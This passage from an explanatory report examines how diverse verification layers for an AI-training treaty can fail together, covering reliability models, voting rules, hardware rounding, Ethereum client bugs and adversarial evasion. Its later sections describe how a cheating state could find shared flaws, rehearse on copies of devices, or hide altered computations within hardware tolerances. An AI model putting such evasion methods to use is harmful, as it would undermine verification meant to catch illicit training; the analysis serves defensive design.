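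Such a mixed pair would be hard to buy today because a supplier's human programmers probably use AI too. The strongest models in these studies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than those a supplier would choose now. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but it is uncertain whether programs will share the ones that remain. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. If that pattern holds, using two suppliers would provide some protection if they used different leading models, but little if they used the same one.

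### What a buyer of verification software should ask

State B should ask each supplier which models and versions wrote the code, and compare the answers before it signs the second contract. It could then require the second supplier to use a different model, though even a different vendor would not remove every shared weakness. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that nine of 17 types of security flaw appeared in code from all three AI platforms tested. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that each model also tends to repeat its own flaws in unrelated programs. Suppliers should therefore give their answers in confidence, because knowing which model wrote the code could help an attacker predict its flaws.

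State B should also ask who chose the method for each critical calculation. If both suppliers let a model choose, two programs in different languages may contain the same wrong formula. State B could assign a different method to each supplier, or have people who do not use AI write the most important parts of one product. It should check the tests as carefully, because a model that confuses two circles when writing a program may confuse them again when writing the tests.

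These questions are easier to answer if the contract requires suppliers to record which models and prompts they use from the start. It is hard to tell where code came from by looking at the code alone. Amplifying notes that when developers use AI inside an editor, the work often appears under their own names.

State B can also test the finished products together by running both on a large set of inputs with known answers and comparing how many inputs each gets wrong and which ones. Since AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, it could add several more and choose the combination that shares the fewest failures. With such results, a buyer of the interceptor software could have picked one of the 11,844 groups of three that never failed, while a buyer who asked only for different languages and vendors could have ended up with a group that failed on 419 inputs.

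## Why do separate efforts fail together, and how much is diversity still worth?

Programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail on the same demands, because some demands are harder than others. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modeled this mathematically. In their model, even when programs are developed completely separately, their failures are statistically independent only if every demand is equally hard, which is very unlikely for any real task.

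### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Eckhardt and Lee treated a program as a random draw from all the programs developers might write for a task. For each demand x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. If 1,000 teams each wrote a program and 20 of the programs failed on a demand, that demand's difficulty would be about 0.02. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that difficulty depends on how the teams work as well as on the task, so different tools or training could change it.

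A single random version fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty of all demands, weighted by how often each one occurs. Now suppose that two teams work separately. On a given demand x, both of their versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so their failures on that demand are independent. But nobody knows which demand will come next, and the probability that both versions fail on a random demand is the average of θ², written E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between demands, equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

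E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure we would get by multiplying the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every demand. Multiplication therefore underestimates the probability of joint failure by the variance.

Suppose that 99% of demands are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Then:

- one version fails with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599;
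- independence predicts that both fail with probability 0.00599² = 0.000036;
- both actually fail with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025.

The two versions fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When the first version fails, the second also fails 42% of the time, although it fails on only 0.6% of demands overall. This is because 83% of the first version's failures occur on hard demands, where the second version has a 50% chance of failing.

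Real tasks can have this kind of uneven difficulty. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used thousands of programs from a contest website to plot difficulty functions for two small problems, and found that a few common bugs largely determined the functions' shape.

In AI verification, a demand is an attempted violation, and a failure is an attempt that goes undetected. A training run only slightly over the limit might be hard for almost any team's design to detect, however carefully State B keeps the teams apart.

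### Forced diversity

Eckhardt and Lee's model leaves the differences between versions to chance. A buyer can instead force diversity by requiring teams to use different methods, tools or algorithms. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty function. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, both versions fail on demand x with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over all demands gives

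E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. If the methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

In the example, suppose that each method makes a different 1% of demands hard. On the remaining 98%, both versions fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001. On the 2% that are hard for one of them, the probability is 0.5 × 0.001. The joint failure rate is

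0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000011.

This is about a third of the value predicted under independence, even though each version is just as unreliable as before. When version A fails, the demand is probably easy under method B, so version B is less likely than usual to fail.

The advantage disappears quickly if the hard demands overlap. If one in ten of the demands that are hard under method A were also hard under method B, the joint failure rate would be about seven times the independence prediction. At one in a hundred, the two would be equal. A supplier claiming independence would have to show that the overlap was no larger than that, but measuring a difficulty function takes many versions, and a real project has two or three. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one experiment, but the experiment was contrived, with errors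 planted by researchers, and establishing the correlation took 13 programs made by one method and 29 by the other. In the Knight–Leveson data they found a positive correlation.

Even with a positive correlation, forcing diversity usually works better than leaving it to chance. If two versions made by method A are as good a pair as two made by method B, a mixed pair is on average at least as good as either. The condition matters because a buyer who insists on an unusual method may get a much worse second version, and the pair could then be less reliable than two versions made by the better method. But two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can produce a better pair than the two best methods. These results apply when one correct version is enough. With majority voting among three, Littlewood and Miller found cases in which using different methods makes the system worse.

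Theory therefore gives a buyer little help in choosing methods, and experiments have not produced a simple rule either. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* tested various required differences on a large collection of programs. Some combinations reduced failures much more than uncontrolled diversity did, but the gains varied by problem, and requiring more differences did not always help.

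Functional diversity is a strong way of forcing designers to think differently. For example, one part of a reactor's protection system might measure temperature and another pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, applied the same reasoning to such systems and concluded that their failures are still likely to be positively correlated. State B's power meters and network taps measure different things, but a small violation could be hard for both to detect because it uses little extra power and produces little extra traffic.

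### An average pair and an actual pair

Both models describe averages over all the versions that teams might have written, but State B would own one particular pair. Suppose the hard demands in the first example are hard because half of all developers share a single misconception. In a quarter of pairs, both versions contain the resulting fault and fail together on 1% of demands. The other pairs almost never fail together. The average is still 0.25%, but no actual pair has a joint failure rate close to it. Ron and colleagues' groups of AI-written programs were similarly split, mostly between those that never failed and those in which the circle mistake won the vote.

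To find out which kind of pair it has, State B would have to test the two versions together. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. Two such versions would fail together on one demand in a million if their failures were independent. Confirming that rate with the same confidence would take about 4.6 million mock violations, more than State B could realistically stage.

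An assessor can make a rougher estimate with less evidence. Littlewood and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, a pair's average failure rate is at most the failure rate of one version multiplied by the probability of the most common fault. In the example, this limit is 0.006 × 0.5, or 0.003, slightly above the true rate of 0.0025. An assessor who is confident that no fault will appear in more than one version in ten can therefore expect a second version to reduce the average failure rate at least tenfold.

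Any such estimate applies only to a particular mix of demands. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes a test of four of Ron and colleagues' programs on radar points drawn from different distributions. When the points tended to lie closer together, the failure rates of three programs rose by a factor of up to 3.9. A cheating state can choose its demands, so it might shift the mix much further.

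### How testing can make versions more alike

Testing makes each version more reliable, but it can also remove the faults that differ between versions and leave the ones they share. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine the common practice of running the same tests on both versions. Suppose both versions contain the same fault, and any set of tests has a 50% chance of exposing it. If each version is tested with its own set, the fault survives in both with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If they share a set, the fault survives either in both or in neither, so it survives in both with probability 50%.

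Sharing tests can still be the right choice. If tests are hard to write but easy to run, State B should run both sets on both versions. This makes the versions more alike, but the pair becomes more reliable as long as the extra tests find something.

Popov and Littlewood note that instructions can have the same effect as shared tests. When organizers send every team the same clarification of the specification, as Knight and Leveson did, that clarification can remove a fault from every version or, if it is mistaken, add the same fault to all of them.

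In back-to-back testing, the tester runs both versions on the same inputs and investigates only when their outputs differ. Nobody has to work out the right answers beforehand, but the method cannot expose a failure in which both versions give the same wrong output. In the worst case, all joint failures are of this kind. The versions in the first example start with a failure rate of 0.6% each and a joint failure rate of 0.25%. In this worst case, exhaustive back-to-back testing would remove every failure that occurs in only one version, so each version's failure rate would fall to 0.25%. The joint failure rate would stay at 0.25%, so the second version would add nothing. Verification layers that give only a yes-or-no verdict are always in this worst case, because two wrong verdicts on the same input must match.

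Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, counts faults instead of demands. The model assumes that developers draw their mistakes from a common pool, and β is the share of one version's faults that the other version also contains. If testing removes faults from both versions in the same order, β stays about the same on average while both versions improve. If it removes them in unrelated orders, β falls too. When a tenth of the faults remain in each version, an originally shared fault that remains in one has only a 10% chance of remaining in the other, so β falls to a tenth of its original value. This is a reason to have different people write the tests for each version, using different methods.

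Bishop then estimates how many times as reliable as a single version a pair would be, assuming that shared and unshared faults cause failures equally often and that unshared faults cause failures independently:

R = 1 / (β + (1 − β)² p),

where p is the failure rate of one version. With β = 0.01, the gain depends on p as follows:

| Failure rate of one version | Gain from a second version if independent | Gain if 1% of faults are shared |
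|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 |

The gain never exceeds 1/β, or 100 in this case. When the versions are unreliable, most joint failures come from different faults that happen to coincide, and a few shared faults hardly matter. As the versions improve, these coincidences become rare and shared faults cause almost all of the remaining joint failures.

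### Thousands of contest programs

Data from programming contests show a similar ceiling. The Online Judge website sets small programming problems and automatically checks submissions. In *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) ran people's first attempts at three mathematical problems on about 2,500 to 3,200 inputs each. They then removed the worst programs step by step, as a rough imitation of testing, and calculated at each step how much a second version helped.

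When the average program failed on more than about 3% of inputs, pairs failed almost independently. Once the average fell below 1%, the gain from a second version fell increasingly short of what independence predicts, and it leveled off at between 10 and 100 times. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) later examined 36,123 programs for one problem and then 89,402 programs for 60 problems, and most of the findings from the single problem held up. For reliable programs, van der Meulen puts the average gain from a second version at around a hundredfold.

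The contest data also support Bishop's assumption of a common pool of mistakes. For one problem, van der Meulen sorted 8,069 incorrect first attempts into 1,012 groups, each containing programs that failed in the same way. Only a few groups were large, so people often made the same few mistakes even though there were many ways to get the problem wrong.

Mixing programming languages helped in some cases. Pascal programmers made almost none of the loop mistakes that were common in C and C++, so pairing a Pascal program with one in either of those languages was useful. On a problem about whether one number divides the factorial of another, mixed pairs of very reliable programs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. van der Meulen and Revilla caution that few Pascal programs were left at that point, and that their way of removing programs may have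 caused the effect. In the 60-problem study, the overall benefit of mixing languages was low.

These are small programs by volunteers, and some contestants may have copied from each other, so the figure of 100 might not apply to verification software. State B's layers, each of which misses 10% of violations, also need not be nearly independent just because unreliable contest programs were, since those programs had many different faults. If the second layer shared half of the first layer's blind spots, β would be 0.5, and by Bishop's formula adding the second layer would only roughly halve the number of missed violations.

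### Several versions or one good one?

Even a large gain from diversity may not be worth the money if spending it on a single version would have achieved more. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separate development would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defense against mistakes in the requirements.

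Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued for using several versions, especially where failure is expensive. Hatton found that voting in the Knight–Leveson experiment improved reliability by more than the difference between ordinary and state-of-the-art software. Three ordinary versions should therefore be more reliable than one excellent version, even though the three share some failures. Hatton also expected this advantage to grow as development methods improved.

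*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) checked the second claim against data from two experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three versions reduced failures 19-fold when all 27 programs were included and 92-fold when the 15 worst were excluded, although the gain rose and fell in between. The overall increase supports Hatton. The NASA programs showed the opposite pattern. Voting reduced failures 64-fold and 12-fold in the two simulated flight conditions where single versions failed most often, but only two- to fivefold in the other four, where the versions were much more reliable. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but together they give no reason to expect that better versions will always gain more from voting.

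Critics of N-version programming argue that if three teams split a fixed budget, each will probably produce a worse version than one team with all the money would. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) summarizes a 2001 analysis by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who compared spending all the available time and money on one version with dividing it among three that vote. Sha concluded that one version was almost always the better choice.

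To match a vote among three of the students' interceptor programs, a single version built with three times the budget would have to be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one. That would be hard to achieve, because programs become harder to improve as they get better. In a large set of IBM data that Littlewood and colleagues cite, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years, so fixing any one of them would have gained very little. For Ron and colleagues' AI-written programs, voting improved reliability only about threefold, and choosing a better model, such as those behind the Codex programs, would have improved it more.

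The Shape of Code notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program. But a project that uses several versions still has to pay for a more precise specification, a mechanism for comparing the versions' outputs, and people to coordinate the work.

A second version can be worth this expense as insurance, even when it does little for average reliability. In a hypothetical example from Littlewood and colleagues, adding one only halves the average failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the rate that a buyer can be 99% sure of not exceeding falls by a factor of ten, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. This would happen if good versions shared most of their few faults, while the additional faults of bad versions differed. State B would then be protected against an unusually bad first version, which it might not recognize until a violation had gone undetected.

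## How should the verdicts of several verifiers be combined?

A state that uses several verification layers needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. If State B's power meters indicate a violation but the chip logs and network taps do not, State B could investigate or dismiss the reading as an error. The choice affects how many violations it catches and how often it accuses an honest partner.

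### Any, majority or all

Suppose each of State B's three layers misses 10% of violations and raises a false alarm on 2% of honest training runs, and that these errors are statistically independent. State B could investigate if any layer raises an alarm, if at least two do, or only if all three do.

The "any" rule misses only the 0.1% of violations that escape all three layers. But a false alarm from any one layer is enough to trigger an investigation, so State B would investigate 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of honest runs. Under the majority rule, a violation escapes if at least two layers miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The same calculation for false alarms gives 0.12%. Under the "all" rule, State B would almost never accuse an honest state, but it would miss 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of violations, compared with 10% if it used a single layer.

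Now suppose that one shared cause, such as a trick that none of the design teams considered, makes all three layers miss the same 5% of violations. Each layer still misses 10% in total if it independently misses 5.3% of the rest.

| State B investigates if | Violations missed, independent layers | Violations missed, shared cause | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer raises an alarm | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
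| A majority do | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.12% |
| All three do | 27% | 19% | 0.0008% |

The "any" rule now misses fifty times as many violations as before, and adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot could not bring the miss rate below 5%. Demands that are hard for every version, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, have a similar effect. The "all" rule improves because the layers' misses now overlap, so all three layers flag more of the remaining violations.

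The majority rule misses 28 times as many violations as the "any" rule when the layers are independent, but only slightly more when the shared cause is present. The "any" rule still raises about fifty times as many false alarms in that case. A state that suspects a large shared blind spot therefore gains little by investigating every alarm, and might do better to put that effort into finding the blind spot.

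State B could also give more weight to its more accurate layers. Suppose the chip logs are right 99% of the time and the taps and meters 70% each. If the logs indicate no violation and the other two indicate one, a majority vote finds a violation. But if violations and honest runs were equally common and the errors independent, an honest run would be about 18 times as likely as a violation.

Kim, Vouk and McAllister tested this kind of weighting in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, using the 20 NASA navigation programs before certification, when some failed on more than half of the inputs. The weighting performed better overall than majority voting, even though the programs' failures were strongly correlated. The method needs a record of how reliable each version is, which State B would not have for a new device that nobody has yet tried to fool.

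### What false accusations cost

Suppose State B checks 1,000 training runs a year and five are violations. The "any" rule would almost certainly catch all five, but it would raise about 59 false alarms, so only one alarm in 13 would be real. The majority rule would usually catch all five, with about one false alarm a year. The "all" rule would catch three or four and raise a false alarm about once in 125 years.

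Treaty partners who fear false accusations may therefore prefer a rule that wastes much of the diversity among their verifiers. Each state is a prover as well as a verifier, so any rule it imposes on its rival will also apply to its own laboratories. A false alarm can harm both sides. Baker and colleagues expect that a focused investigation would cost too much to be routine, that letting the verifier read the prover's code would breach confidentiality, and that shutting down computing clusters during an inquiry could do great economic harm. A state might also worry that its rival would use false alarms as a pretext to look at its secrets.

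The choice is easier if the response depends on the strength of the evidence. Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity, starting with a request for clarification. State B could ask for clarification after one alarm, open a focused investigation after two, and demand a pause only after three. Nearly all of the 59 false alarms would then lead only to a question. But a violation that two layers missed would get the same response, at least until State B received an unsatisfactory answer.

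A majority rule makes sense only if the layers can detect the same violation. If satellite images are the only evidence of a hidden data center, a state that waits for a second layer to agree will never act. Likewise, if State B requires two cryptographic proofs of the same declaration, it should reject the declaration when either proof fails.

### When correct programs disagree

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) pointed out in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that correct programs can disagree. The assumption so far, that a disagreement means at least one layer is wrong, therefore does not always hold. Because computers round numbers, two correct programs that calculate a value in different ways can get slightly different results. The difference rarely matters unless the programs compare the value with a threshold. If the results fall on opposite sides of it,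 the programs may then do completely different things.

Two correct programs might estimate the size of a training run at 0.99999 × 10^24 and 1.00001 × 10^24 operations. If the limit is 10^24, only the second would report a violation. Adding a third program settles this comparison, because two of the three must agree. But *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, explains that a second comparison can separate those two. Three correct programs can then give three different answers, leaving the voter without a majority.

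Rounding does not solve the problem, because two nearly equal results can still round to different values. To the nearest ten, 14.9 rounds to 10 and 15.1 to 20. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no other rule works either, if each program has to apply it without seeing the others' results. A rule that always gave neighboring numbers the same value would have to give 1 and 2 the same value, then 2 and 3, and so on, until every number had the same value and the comparison was useless. A tolerance only moves the problem, because if State B overlooks anything up to 1% above the limit, the programs can disagree about runs near 1.01 × 10^24 instead.

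Tolerances also make it unclear which results agree. One result may be within tolerance of a second, and the second within tolerance of a third, while the first and third are too far apart. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) note that this problem gets worse as the number of versions grows. In an example from their work on weighted voting, one program outputs 3.4, four output 3.3, and the acceptable range is 3.4 to 3.6. A voter with a tolerance above 0.1 treats all five outputs as equal, although four of them are wrong.

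Brilliant and colleagues suggested that a program should warn the voter when a value is too close to a threshold, so that the voter can ignore that program's result. This leaves fewer votes, and sometimes none. Disagreement near a threshold usually passes when the inputs change, but it can become permanent if programs store earlier decisions. Suppose State B's layers each keep a running total of the computing a project has used. If they disagree once about whether a job counts, their totals may differ for the rest of the project.

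State B could avoid much of this by having the layers report measurements and margins of error instead of verdicts, then comparing the combined estimate with the limit once. According to the textbook chapter, it is impractical for programs to agree on their values before every comparison, but a treaty would require far fewer comparisons than a flight-control program. All the layers would share the comparison component, though it could be simple enough to check very thoroughly.

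### Re-running AI computations on different hardware

Rounding is a particular problem when State B re-runs part of State A's declared training. AI chips add up long lists of rounded numbers, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to calculating 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. The answer should be 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip returns 0.0020, but its L40S chip returns 0 because it loses the small numbers when it adds them to the large ones. Over a whole training run, such differences can add up to a noticeably different model.

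Even one type of chip can give varying results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through the same software, produced 80 different answers. The software was set to choose the most likely next word each time, so the answers were not meant to vary. State B therefore cannot treat every mismatch as evidence of cheating.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes three ways to deal with this: fix the order of the operations, use whole numbers (which computers can add exactly), or accept results within a tolerance. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to reproducing a trained model's outputs exactly and think fairly simple methods could remove each of them. But State A would have to run its models in the prescribed way, which might slow them down.

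Badash and colleagues avoid that drawback by imitating the chip in software. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, then repeated the same steps on an ordinary processor. In their tests, the software reproduced every matrix multiplication exactly, as long as they knew which chip had done the original work. State B could therefore check Nvidia matrix multiplications, which make up most of an AI computation, on hardware of a different design without allowing any tolerance. It would still have to reproduce the other steps, and it would need separate software to imitate another maker's chip.

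If State B uses a tolerance instead, the tolerance must be wide enough for every kind of hardware it accepts as honest, and a cheater can hide deviations within it. Karvonen and colleagues measured this effect in checks of model-generated text. The verifier re-ran each model with the same random seed, which made more than 98% of the tokens (words or parts of words) match, and scored the remaining differences. For two of the three models, accepting several hardware setups hardly affected detection. For the third, honest differences between A100 and H200 chips hid the smallest deviations, such as a slightly wrong setting for how randomly the model chooses words. Using the same hardware as the provider made these deviations detectable again, and a different way of combining the scores also helped. State B should therefore set a separate tolerance for each type of chip where it can.

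*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who tries to change a model's answer by making small alterations throughout the calculation, each within the permitted tolerance. When the tolerance was the largest rounding error theoretically possible, attacks on one language model succeeded up to 58.6% of the time. When the tolerance was based on measured differences between four types of Nvidia chip, none of the attacks on the three models succeeded, even with the measured limits tripled, and 1,000 honest runs per model raised no false alarms. Measurement thus greatly reduced the trade-off between missed cheating and false alarms, at least for running finished models. Training is harder because small differences have longer to accumulate.

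### Ethereum's experience with several client programs

The Ethereum network has relied on separately developed programs for years, with large sums of money at stake. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers keep without a central operator. Participants called validators vote on which blocks of transactions to add. Each validator runs an execution client, which processes the transactions, and a consensus client, which handles the voting. Several teams write competing versions of both. A block becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, once two-thirds of the validators have voted for it.

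Under the two-thirds rule, the damage a faulty client can do depends on its share of the votes. If it has less than a third, the other validators can still finalize correct blocks. With more than a third, it can prevent the network from finalizing anything, and with more than two-thirds, it can finalize a wrong block. eth2book's *Part 2* quotes the researcher Danny Ryan on another threshold, one half, above which a faulty client can control which blocks the network builds on before finalization.

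Faults in less popular clients have done little harm. On January 21, 2024, a bug in the Ethereum execution client Nethermind knocked out some validators, but CoinDesk (2024) called the incident manageable. Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug* reports that the bug affected 8% of validators and that developers fixed it within four hours. At the time, 84% of validators used another execution client, Geth. Ethereum could not have finalized any blocks if Geth had stopped working instead, and Geth's users had enough votes to finalize an invalid block if Geth had accepted one.

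In December 2025, a bug appeared in the consensus client Prysm after the Fusaka network upgrade. TodayOnChain reports that participation in voting fell to 74.7%, about eight percentage points above the level needed for finality, and later recovered to nearly 99%. Prysm had around a 23% share before the incident, while Lighthouse, the most popular consensus client, had 51%, according to BeInCrypto's *Ethereum validators lost over 1 million to Prysm bug*. The same fault in Lighthouse would therefore have stopped finality.

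Faults that affect most validators have been much more serious. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* describes how an upgrade called Pectra caused a long loss of finality on Holesky, an Ethereum test network, in February 2025. A configuration mistake led most validators to vote for an invalid chain of blocks. A minority client kept producing valid blocks, but *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* explains that, under the network's voting rule, the majority's votes prevented those blocks from becoming final.

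A fault can gain votes because one client is popular, or because two clients have the same weakness and their shares add up. In May 2023, Prysm and a smaller client, Teku, both struggled to process a flood of outdated votes, and the main network temporarily lost finality. Lighthouse, which already discarded such votes, kept running. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* reports that many people credited client diversity with letting the network recover without manual intervention.

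State B can count its own layers in the same way. The same trusted computers analyze both the tap and the meter readings, so under a majority rule among three layers, a fault in those computers would affect two of the three votes and could overrule the chip logs, however different the taps and meters are. State B should either count the taps and meters as one vote or let an alarm from the logs alone start an investigation.

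## What changes when someone is trying to cause the failure?

The bugs that hit Ethereum and the failures in the programming experiments were accidents. Nobody had looked for an input that would defeat several versions at once. A state that wanted to hide a training run would look for one, and would keep using it for as long as it worked. It is enough against accidents that State B's layers rarely fail together, but when an opponent chooses the input, what matters is whether they can fail together at all and how hard it is to find an input that makes them do so.

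### One input in a billion

Suppose State B checks State A's records with two programs. Each program wrongly accepts one of a billion possible false records, and both accept the same one. If false records arrived at random, a million a day, that record would get past both programs about once every 1,000 days. But if State A knows which record it is, it can submit that one every time, and the second program adds no protection. If the programs accepted different false records, no false record would get past both, even though each program would be individually as reliable as before.

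Random testing could hardly tell these cases apart. Even after 4.6 billion test records without a joint error, State B could be only 99% confident that the joint failure rate is at most one in a billion, and it could not conclude that the rate is zero.

The size of the overlap still affects how long a blind search takes. If State A has copies of both programs and can try 10,000 records a second, it can test a billion in about 28 hours. Reading the code may be quicker, especially if the fatal record is a special case, such as the longest one allowed. Nogueira and colleagues found that AI-written programs shared failures more often on such edge cases, which is where an attacker would start.

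If State A has no copies of the programs and must test its guesses on State B's live system, its first guess will almost certainly expose it. A pair of programs that State A cannot test in private can therefore be safer than a pair it can, even if the first pair has a larger overlap.

### Using probability against an attacker

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that models of accidental failure can also describe deliberate attacks. To the common objection from security engineers that a deliberate attack leaves nothing random to model, they reply that the defender still doesn't know what the attacker will try or when, and that the attacker doesn't know every fault in the system. A probability then expresses how strongly someone believes something, given what that person knows. Littlewood and Strigini admit that past data are almost no guide to one-off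 attacks by hostile governments, which is the case that matters to State B. They find the models useful mainly for comparing designs and exposing an expert's assumptions to criticism.

They apply Littlewood and Miller's formula to two intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a computer system. The difficulty function becomes the probability that a detector misses a given attack. Nobody can measure this for every possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini group attacks by type. If at least one of the detectors is equally good against all attacks of the same type, and the two don't affect each other, then

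P(both miss) = Σ P(i) · QA(i) · QB(i),

where P(i) is the share of attacks that belong to type i, and QA(i) and QB(i) are the shares of that type that each detector misses.

The formula supports what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, or choosing each layer to be strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. Suppose State B's chip logs miss 1% of undeclared runs and 50% of falsely described ones, while its network taps miss 50% and 1%, respectively. If the two kinds of violation are equally common, each layer misses about a quarter of all violations. Both layers would miss the same violation 6.5% of the time if their failures were independent, but they do so only 0.5% of the time.

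There might also be a third kind of violation, perhaps a run split into many small jobs, that each layer misses half the time. If one violation in a hundred were of this kind, the pair's average miss rate would rise to only 0.75%. But a state that knew of the weakness would cheat only in this way, and the pair would miss 25% of its violations. State B should therefore judge its layers by the kind of violation they handle worst. Littlewood and Strigini complained that published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only averages, even though attackers control the mix of attacks.

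### A different flaw for each layer

If no single trick defeats every layer, State A can look for a separate flaw in each and use them together. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which hold the top level of its address system. One working server is enough to keep the service going, so an attacker has to defeat all 13. If that means breaking into 13 buildings or guessing 13 good passwords, it takes about 13 times the effort of defeating one server. If all the servers contain the same defect, defeating the other 12 takes almost no extra effort. If one corrupted server can subvert the rest, the attacker needs to defeat only the weakest, so adding servers can make the system easier to attack.

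Even in the best of these cases, the attacker's costs only add up, while the probabilities of independent accidental failures multiply. Suppose each of State B's layers misses 10% of ordinary violations, and finding a reliable way around any one layer costs $10 million:

| Layers | Ordinary violations missed by all, if independent | Cost of defeating all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $10 million |
| 2 | 1% | $20 million |
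| 3 | 0.1% | $30 million |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $60 million |

Adding a sixth layer to five makes a joint miss ten times less likely but raises the attacker's costs by only a fifth. A state that buys tens of thousands of AI chips could pay any of these sums. It could also assign a separate team to each layer, so that the whole search would take only as long as the slowest team needed.

The total effort needed to defeat several layers is only roughly the sum of the effort each one takes. It may be lower if one attack makes the next easier. In *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, Coffman and Gearhart (2019) expect the effort per target to start out constant and then fall as the attacker learns what the variants have in common, until diversity brings no further benefit. The total may instead be higher because all the flaws have to work on the same violation at the same time, and State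 B may fix one while State A is still looking for the next.

How much this helps depends on how fast State B fixes flaws. Suppose State A needs three years on average to find a usable flaw in a layer, and each flaw lasts a year before State B fixes it. State A then has a way around any given layer a quarter of the time. If the searches and fixes in different layers are unrelated, it has a way around all three at once only 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the time. If State A needs one year and the flaws last three, the figure is 42%. A flaw in a chip's circuits may last as long as the chip, so a patient state could collect such flaws until it had one for every layer.

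### When a failed attempt raises an alarm

The chances of getting past each layer also multiply again if State A risks exposure at every layer. Suppose its method has a 70% chance of getting past each layer unnoticed, and any failure alerts State B. The chance of getting past three layers is then 0.7³, or 34%, and past six it is 12%. More money doesn't directly help State A, because it cannot buy a second attempt once it is caught. Coffman and Gearhart note that attacks on diverse systems tend to leave traces, such as crashes and odd log entries, because the attacker has to probe each variant or steal a copy to study.

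State A can improve its odds by practicing on its own copies of the devices. If practice raises its chance of getting past each layer from 70% to 95%, it will get past all three 86% of the time. It may well have copies, since no state would want a rival's sealed device in its data centers without examining one first.

State B can withhold the information that State A would need for a realistic rehearsal. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, that information is which records State B will check, chosen at random. State A can study the procedure for years without learning this, so the 96% chance of catching a false record holds against an opponent too, provided that State A cannot predict or influence the choice and that the check itself works.

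### Flaws that operating systems share

*Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) used the US National Vulnerability Database to study how often separately developed products contain the same security flaw. The study covered 2,270 vulnerabilities, or faults that an attacker can use, reported between 1994 and 2011 in 11 operating systems from the Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD families.

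Their strictest comparison assumes a locked-down server that runs no unnecessary applications and that an attacker can reach only over the network. Some pairs of systems still shared many flaws:

| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 183 | 138 | 85 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 62 | 90 | 33 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 28 | 69 | 13 |
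| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 108 | 183 | 3 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 62 | 28 | 0 |

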